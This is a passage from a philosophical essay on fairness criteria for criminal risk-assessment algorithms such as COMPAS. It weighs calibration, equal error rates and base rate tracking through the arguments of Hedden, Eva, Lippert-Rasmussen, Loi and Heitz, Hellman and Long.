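5. A criterion that is unnecessary for predictions based on a person's own history may be necessary for predictions based on other people.
6. Therefore Hedden has not shown that toolmakers may ignore the other criteria.

Viganò and colleagues illustrate step 4 with car insurance. A driver whose premium depends on their own accidents has little to complain about, but a driver who pays more because other people of the same age drive badly might object. Better predictions might justify basing premiums on age, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. Equal error rates could make the harm proportionate. They do not claim that any particular criterion does this, only that the coin example cannot rule it out.

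A second version of the example in Hedden's paper seems to answer them. It starts with any calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending, including one trained on other people's records, and randomly assigns the people scored to two rooms. Depending on who ends up in which room, the algorithm can violate all ten criteria, yet it is not unfair to anyone because of their room. The source of the data therefore can't make equal error rates necessary.

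Viganò and colleagues could still object that race matters in a way that room membership doesn't. This is a better objection, but it no longer depends on the difference between people and coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such views. Lazar and Stone, for example, argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the toolmaker could improve that accuracy without unreasonably harming predictions for others. On that view, the gap between rooms A and B is harmless because the rooms aren't the product of generations of discrimination. Hedden accepts that race differs from room membership in this way, but needs only one fair case to show that a criterion is not always necessary. A critic can accept the coin example and still hold that equal error rates are necessary for races in particular.

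A defendant's claim to be treated as an individual is hard to satisfy even without an algorithm. A judge who looks only at the defendant's record still relies on experience of what other people with similar records went on to do. If that is wrong, the objection applies to this judge as well as to one who uses a risk score.

### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva agrees with Hedden that fairness is partly about accurate predictions but disagrees about which criterion captures it. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a workshop paper, Eva argued in 2022 that group calibration is not sufficient for fairness and that *base rate tracking* is necessary. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, gives the reasoning, which comes to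 this:

1. A fair algorithm treats groups differently only as far as they differ in relevant ways.
2. For a prediction, the relevant difference between two groups is the difference between their base rates.
3. Therefore the gap between their average scores should be no larger than the gap between their base rates.
4. Treating different groups as if they were alike is also unfair, so the gap should be no smaller either.

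In the district score example, the base rates were 46 per cent in group A and 34 per cent in group B. Suppose the toolmaker labels the north 0.1 and the south 0.9. The score is still group-calibrated and monotonically calibrated, but group A averages 0.74 and group B 0.26. The gap between the averages is 48 points, four times the gap between the base rates. A judge who treated these scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the difference between the groups.

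Relabelling the districts with their reoffending rates, 0.3 and 0.5, would satisfy base rate tracking, with group averages of 0.46 and 0.34. Stewart and colleagues prove that any score that is well-calibrated within groups satisfies base rate tracking. However, a court that detained everyone in the south would still hold the same people, including the 20 low-risk members of A. Checking for base rate tracking can therefore detect misleading numbers but not the information that the toolmaker left out. It also can't be applied to COMPAS deciles, because they are not on the same scale as the base rates.

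The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to step 4. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry a weapon, and many people see this as a model of fairness. But the example is about a decision, and Eva's criterion is about predictions. An airport can treat everyone alike without believing that everyone is equally risky. Eva's example is a tool that predicts similar reoffending rates for men and women when women's actual rate is much lower. This seems unfair to women, but the unfairness is easiest to see when we imagine a court detaining them because of those predictions.

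Eva's criterion still conflicts with equal average scores for each outcome. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes "Spanning", another weakened form of well-calibration that avoids this conflict.

### A hiring committee

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses an ordinary hiring decision to argue that fairness does not require calibration. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee assesses each application without regard to sex and correctly judges 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones.

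| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Judged qualified who really are | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

The committee's verdict has equal error rates but is far from group-calibrated. Lippert-Rasmussen argues:

1. The committee is not unfairly biased, since changing an applicant's sex would never change the verdict.
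2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in whether a failure of calibration is unfair.
3. Therefore a failure of group calibration need not be unfair in sentencing either.

Denying step 1 has awkward results. If the committee gave every man a few extra points, it would reduce the gap between 84 and 27 per cent, but men judged qualified might still be more likely to be qualified than women judged qualified. A defender of calibration would then have to call the procedure unfair to men even though it gave them extra points.

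Step 2 is easier to attack. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences between the two cases, such as that a court harms people while an employer benefits them, or that a court acts for the state, and reasonably finds none of them decisive. But the cases also differ in that the committee could calibrate its verdicts only by holding women to a higher standard, whereas COMPAS comes close to group calibration by race without using race. The hiring example is therefore good evidence that fairness does not require calibration when calibrating means judging people by their sex, but weaker evidence about a tool whose maker can achieve calibration by using better information about each person.

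This is also where Lippert-Rasmussen and Hedden disagree most directly. The unlabelled coins and the job applicants both force a choice between calibration and ignoring group membership. Hedden's preference for calibration seems harmless when the groups are rooms, but it is much less attractive when an employer would have to mark down every woman's application.

### The parole judge

Loi and Heitz conclude, more narrowly, that departing from group calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, using a definition from Lippert-Rasmussen. The definition requires that a decision-maker treat someone worse than another person because they belong to a socially significant group. It also requires either that acts of that kind leave the group worse off relative to others, or that the decision-maker act from hostility or a belief that the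 group is inferior.

Their example of unfair miscalibration is a film recommendation service. Users take a film's score to be their chance of enjoying it, and watch the film if the score is above 0.5. A film they enjoy is worth 1 and a film they dislike is worth −1. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. If a man's score is 0.6 but his actual chance of enjoying the film is 40 per cent, he watches it and is 0.2 worse off on average than if he had not. The service makes men worse off because they are men, so it discriminates against them.

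In the other example, a judge decides whether to parole men and women whose base rates differ. The judge starts with a score that is well-calibrated within each group, then uses a different cutoff for each sex so that both error rates are equal. The resulting high-risk and low-risk labels are not group-calibrated. Loi and Heitz argue:

1. Without hostility or a belief in inferiority, a practice is wrongful discrimination only if it leaves one group worse off than another.
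2. The practice harms only people who are denied parole and would not have reoffended, and it harms each of them equally.
3. With equal false positive rates, men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same harm on average.
4. Therefore neither group is worse off, and the judge does not discriminate, although the labels are not group-calibrated.

One objection is that the score was calibrated and only the coarse label made from it was not. Loi and Heitz anticipate the charge that focusing on the label is ad hoc. They reply that the label, rather than the score, can make a group worse off because the label decides whether a prisoner goes free, whereas film viewers act on the score itself.

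The reply explains the choice of label, but it also means the example proves less. Applying any ordinary cutoff to a group-calibrated score can produce labels with unequal predictive values, so few defenders of group calibration would require labels to meet it. Loi and Heitz give a better answer elsewhere in the paper. The judge could apply one cutoff to a score that a toolmaker has deliberately miscalibrated to equalise the error rates. The prisoners would receive the same labels, but the underlying score would violate group calibration.

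A more serious problem is that equal false positive rates equalise the harm per non-reoffender, not the harm per prisoner. The earlier groups of 100 people have base rates of 60 and 40 per cent. If the labels give both groups a false positive rate of 33.3 per cent, they wrongly keep about 13 people in prison from the group with 40 non-reoffenders and 20 from the group with 60. Loi and Heitz say their argument needs the same average outcome for male and female defendants, but here the average outcome is worse for the group with the lower base rate.

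Their conclusion still holds if the judge equalises the harm per prisoner instead. If labels are group-calibrated, the group with the higher base rate of reoffending must have a larger share of its prisoners labelled high-risk. A larger share of that group is then wrongly denied parole, unless everyone labelled high-risk would reoffend, so group-calibrated labels are incompatible with equal harm per prisoner too. But the example no longer supports the special importance of equal error rates, which depends on comparing only the people who would not have reoffended.

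### People who would not reoffend

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a reason for making that comparison. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues:

1. Fairness usually concerns what we do to people, not what we believe about them.
2. Equal predictive accuracy tells us what to believe about a person with a given score, while error rates bear on how we should use the score.
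3. Fair treatment requires giving wrongful detention and wrongful release the same relative weight in every group.
4. If the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups, something may be wrong with the weights or the data.
5. Therefore unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness.

In ProPublica's counts, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman does not conclude from this alone that COMPAS was unfair, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the coin example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B although the algorithm applies the same rule to both. The difference is a reason to investigate, for instance by checking whether police practices have distorted the records. Hellman prefers to remedy unfairness by making the tool more accurate, which may involve using race to decide which other facts count. If unstable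 housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, a tool could count it only for white defendants.

The usual answer to arguments from error rates is that a judge cannot treat non-reoffenders equally, because nobody knows who they are when the decision is made. If reoffending is partly a matter of chance, there may not even be a fact to know. The philosopher Robert Long defends a version of this answer in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which Lippert-Rasmussen reconstructs as follows:

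1. A higher false positive rate gives members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to a group with a lower one.
2. If an inequality gives people no such reason, they have no complaint about it on grounds of procedural fairness.
3. If nobody has a complaint, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.
4. Therefore unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair.

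Long argues that a Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly labelled high-risk would have received the same label if they had been white and given the same answers, so being white would not have reduced the risk of error. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this argument against requiring equal error rates convincing but notes that it works equally well against calibration. For example, an unqualified man might have a 10 per cent chance of fooling a hiring committee, and would have had the same chance as a woman. He has no reason to wish he were a woman, even though the same verdict implies a different probability of being qualified for men and women. Long's test identifies procedures that use group membership, such as adding three points to every Black defendant's score, but it can't distinguish calibration from equal error rates.

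The test also depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine the defendant as white. If the police had stopped this imagined defendant less often, the record might have been shorter and the score lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that race consists partly of social facts such as heavy policing. On that view, it makes little sense to change the defendant's race but keep the same record. If the record changes too, a defendant could have good reason to wish to be white.

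A court can care about non-reoffenders without being able to identify them. A county choosing between two tools can estimate how many non-reoffenders of each race would be jailed under each one, just as a health agency can compare the side effects of two vaccines without knowing who will suffer them. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher David Grant considers the difficulty of identifying non-reoffenders part of the problem. Poor people who would not reoffend often lack the evidence to prove it, such as a stable address, and Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

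These replies give policymakers a reason to look at error rates and reduce the number of mistakes, but they give a judge no reason to release only one of two defendants who look equally risky.

### Predictions and decisions

Much of the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hedden and Eva evaluate predictions, while Loi and Heitz's parole judge example and Hellman's argument concern what happens to people as a result. Hedden explicitly allows different thresholds to correct unjust outcomes, and so could accept a parole judge who applies them to well-calibrated scores. Long also accepts different thresholds when a mistake harms one group more than another, for example if unnecessarily high bail does more damage to people who are already poor.

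Viganò and colleagues fall partly on both sides. Their objection starts with how a toolmaker arrives at a probability, but the conditions they think might justify it concern the harm from wrong decisions. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee is also a mixed case, since its verdict is a prediction but also almost a decision.

Hedden compares a risk tool to a congestion charge. If the charge is hard on low-paid drivers, a city can keep it and cut their income tax instead of adding many exemptions. Similarly, a state could keep an accurate score and address racial inequality through sentencing reform or reparations. Hedden acknowledges that the weakness of this proposal is practical. The company that sells a score can't change the tax code, and the legislature may refuse to. When no better remedy is available, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm.

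Some critics think it is a mistake to judge predictions separately from their effects. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. This concern is reasonable for scores that judges often ignore or that counties use with different cutoffs. It is less convincing when a score largely determines an outcome, as with the credits federal prisoners can earn. If a Black woman's score overstates her risk relative to a white woman's, the error can directly affect how soon she leaves prison.

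As a condition on predictions, group calibration protects people from a reader who assumes that equal scores mean equal risks. If every reader knew each group's calibration curve and corrected for it, miscalibration would do no harm. Real judges rarely have that information, so a toolmaker who knowingly gives them miscalibrated scores makes one group suffer for the judges' mistakes. This is a strong reason to want group calibration in a tool for courts, but it depends on how people use the tool, so it does not show that fairness always requires group calibration.

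### Is a backwards ranking unfair or only useless?

Hedden's list of criteria does not include monotonic calibration, perhaps because a score that fails it looks more like a bad tool than a biased one. But there is a simple argument that it matters for fairness:

1. A court that detains people because of their risk should not detain someone and release a riskier person without some other reason.
2. If risk falls as the score rises, a cutoff can make the court do exactly this.
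3. Therefore applying a cutoff to such a score can be unfair to the person with the lower risk.

The two people may belong to the same group, as in the within-group unfairness that Okati and colleagues described. In the two-group table, group A has scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If all 15 people at 0.4 swapped scores with 15 of the 35 people at 0.6, those now at 0.4 would reoffend at a rate of 60 per cent and those now at 0.6 at a rate of 51 per cent. A court with a cutoff of 0.5 would then detain 15 people with a 40 per cent risk and release 15 with a 60 per cent risk. The group's average score would still be 0.52, so the swap would not affect base rate tracking.

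Eva discusses a similar swap between a well-qualified and a poorly qualified loan applicant. The swap is unfair to the well-qualified applicant compared with the other, but it need not be unfair to the group as a whole, since one member gains what the other loses. Likewise, under Hedden's definitions, treating someone worse for no reason is unfair to that person even if it is not unfair because of their group. Monotonic calibration is therefore a plausible requirement of fairness between individuals.

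The best objection is that every imperfect tool ranks some people wrongly, and we don't usually call all of those mistakes unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness in an algorithm is not a moral concern in itself but becomes one when it shuts people out of important opportunities everywhere. On this view, a reversed score wastes information but is not unfair in itself.

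But a reversal differs from an ordinary mistake because it affects everyone with a given score and shows up in the records. A person the court detained can point out that the court's reason for detaining them applied more strongly to people it released. The seriousness of this complaint depends on what the toolmaker knew. A reversal based on a dozen people may be noise, and an agency that leaves it alone wrongs nobody. But if thousands of people have each score, an agency that keeps using the same cutoff is knowingly detaining the wrong people.

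The complaint is more about the cutoff than the scores. A fully reversed score is harmless if everyone knows that 1 is the riskiest score, and the court can correct a dip by merging the scores involved. Flat stretches are a milder problem. If people who score 2 and people who score 3 both have a 20 per cent risk, a court that puts its cutoff between them jails one group and frees the other for no reason. The court can avoid this by moving the cutoff, without changing the scores.
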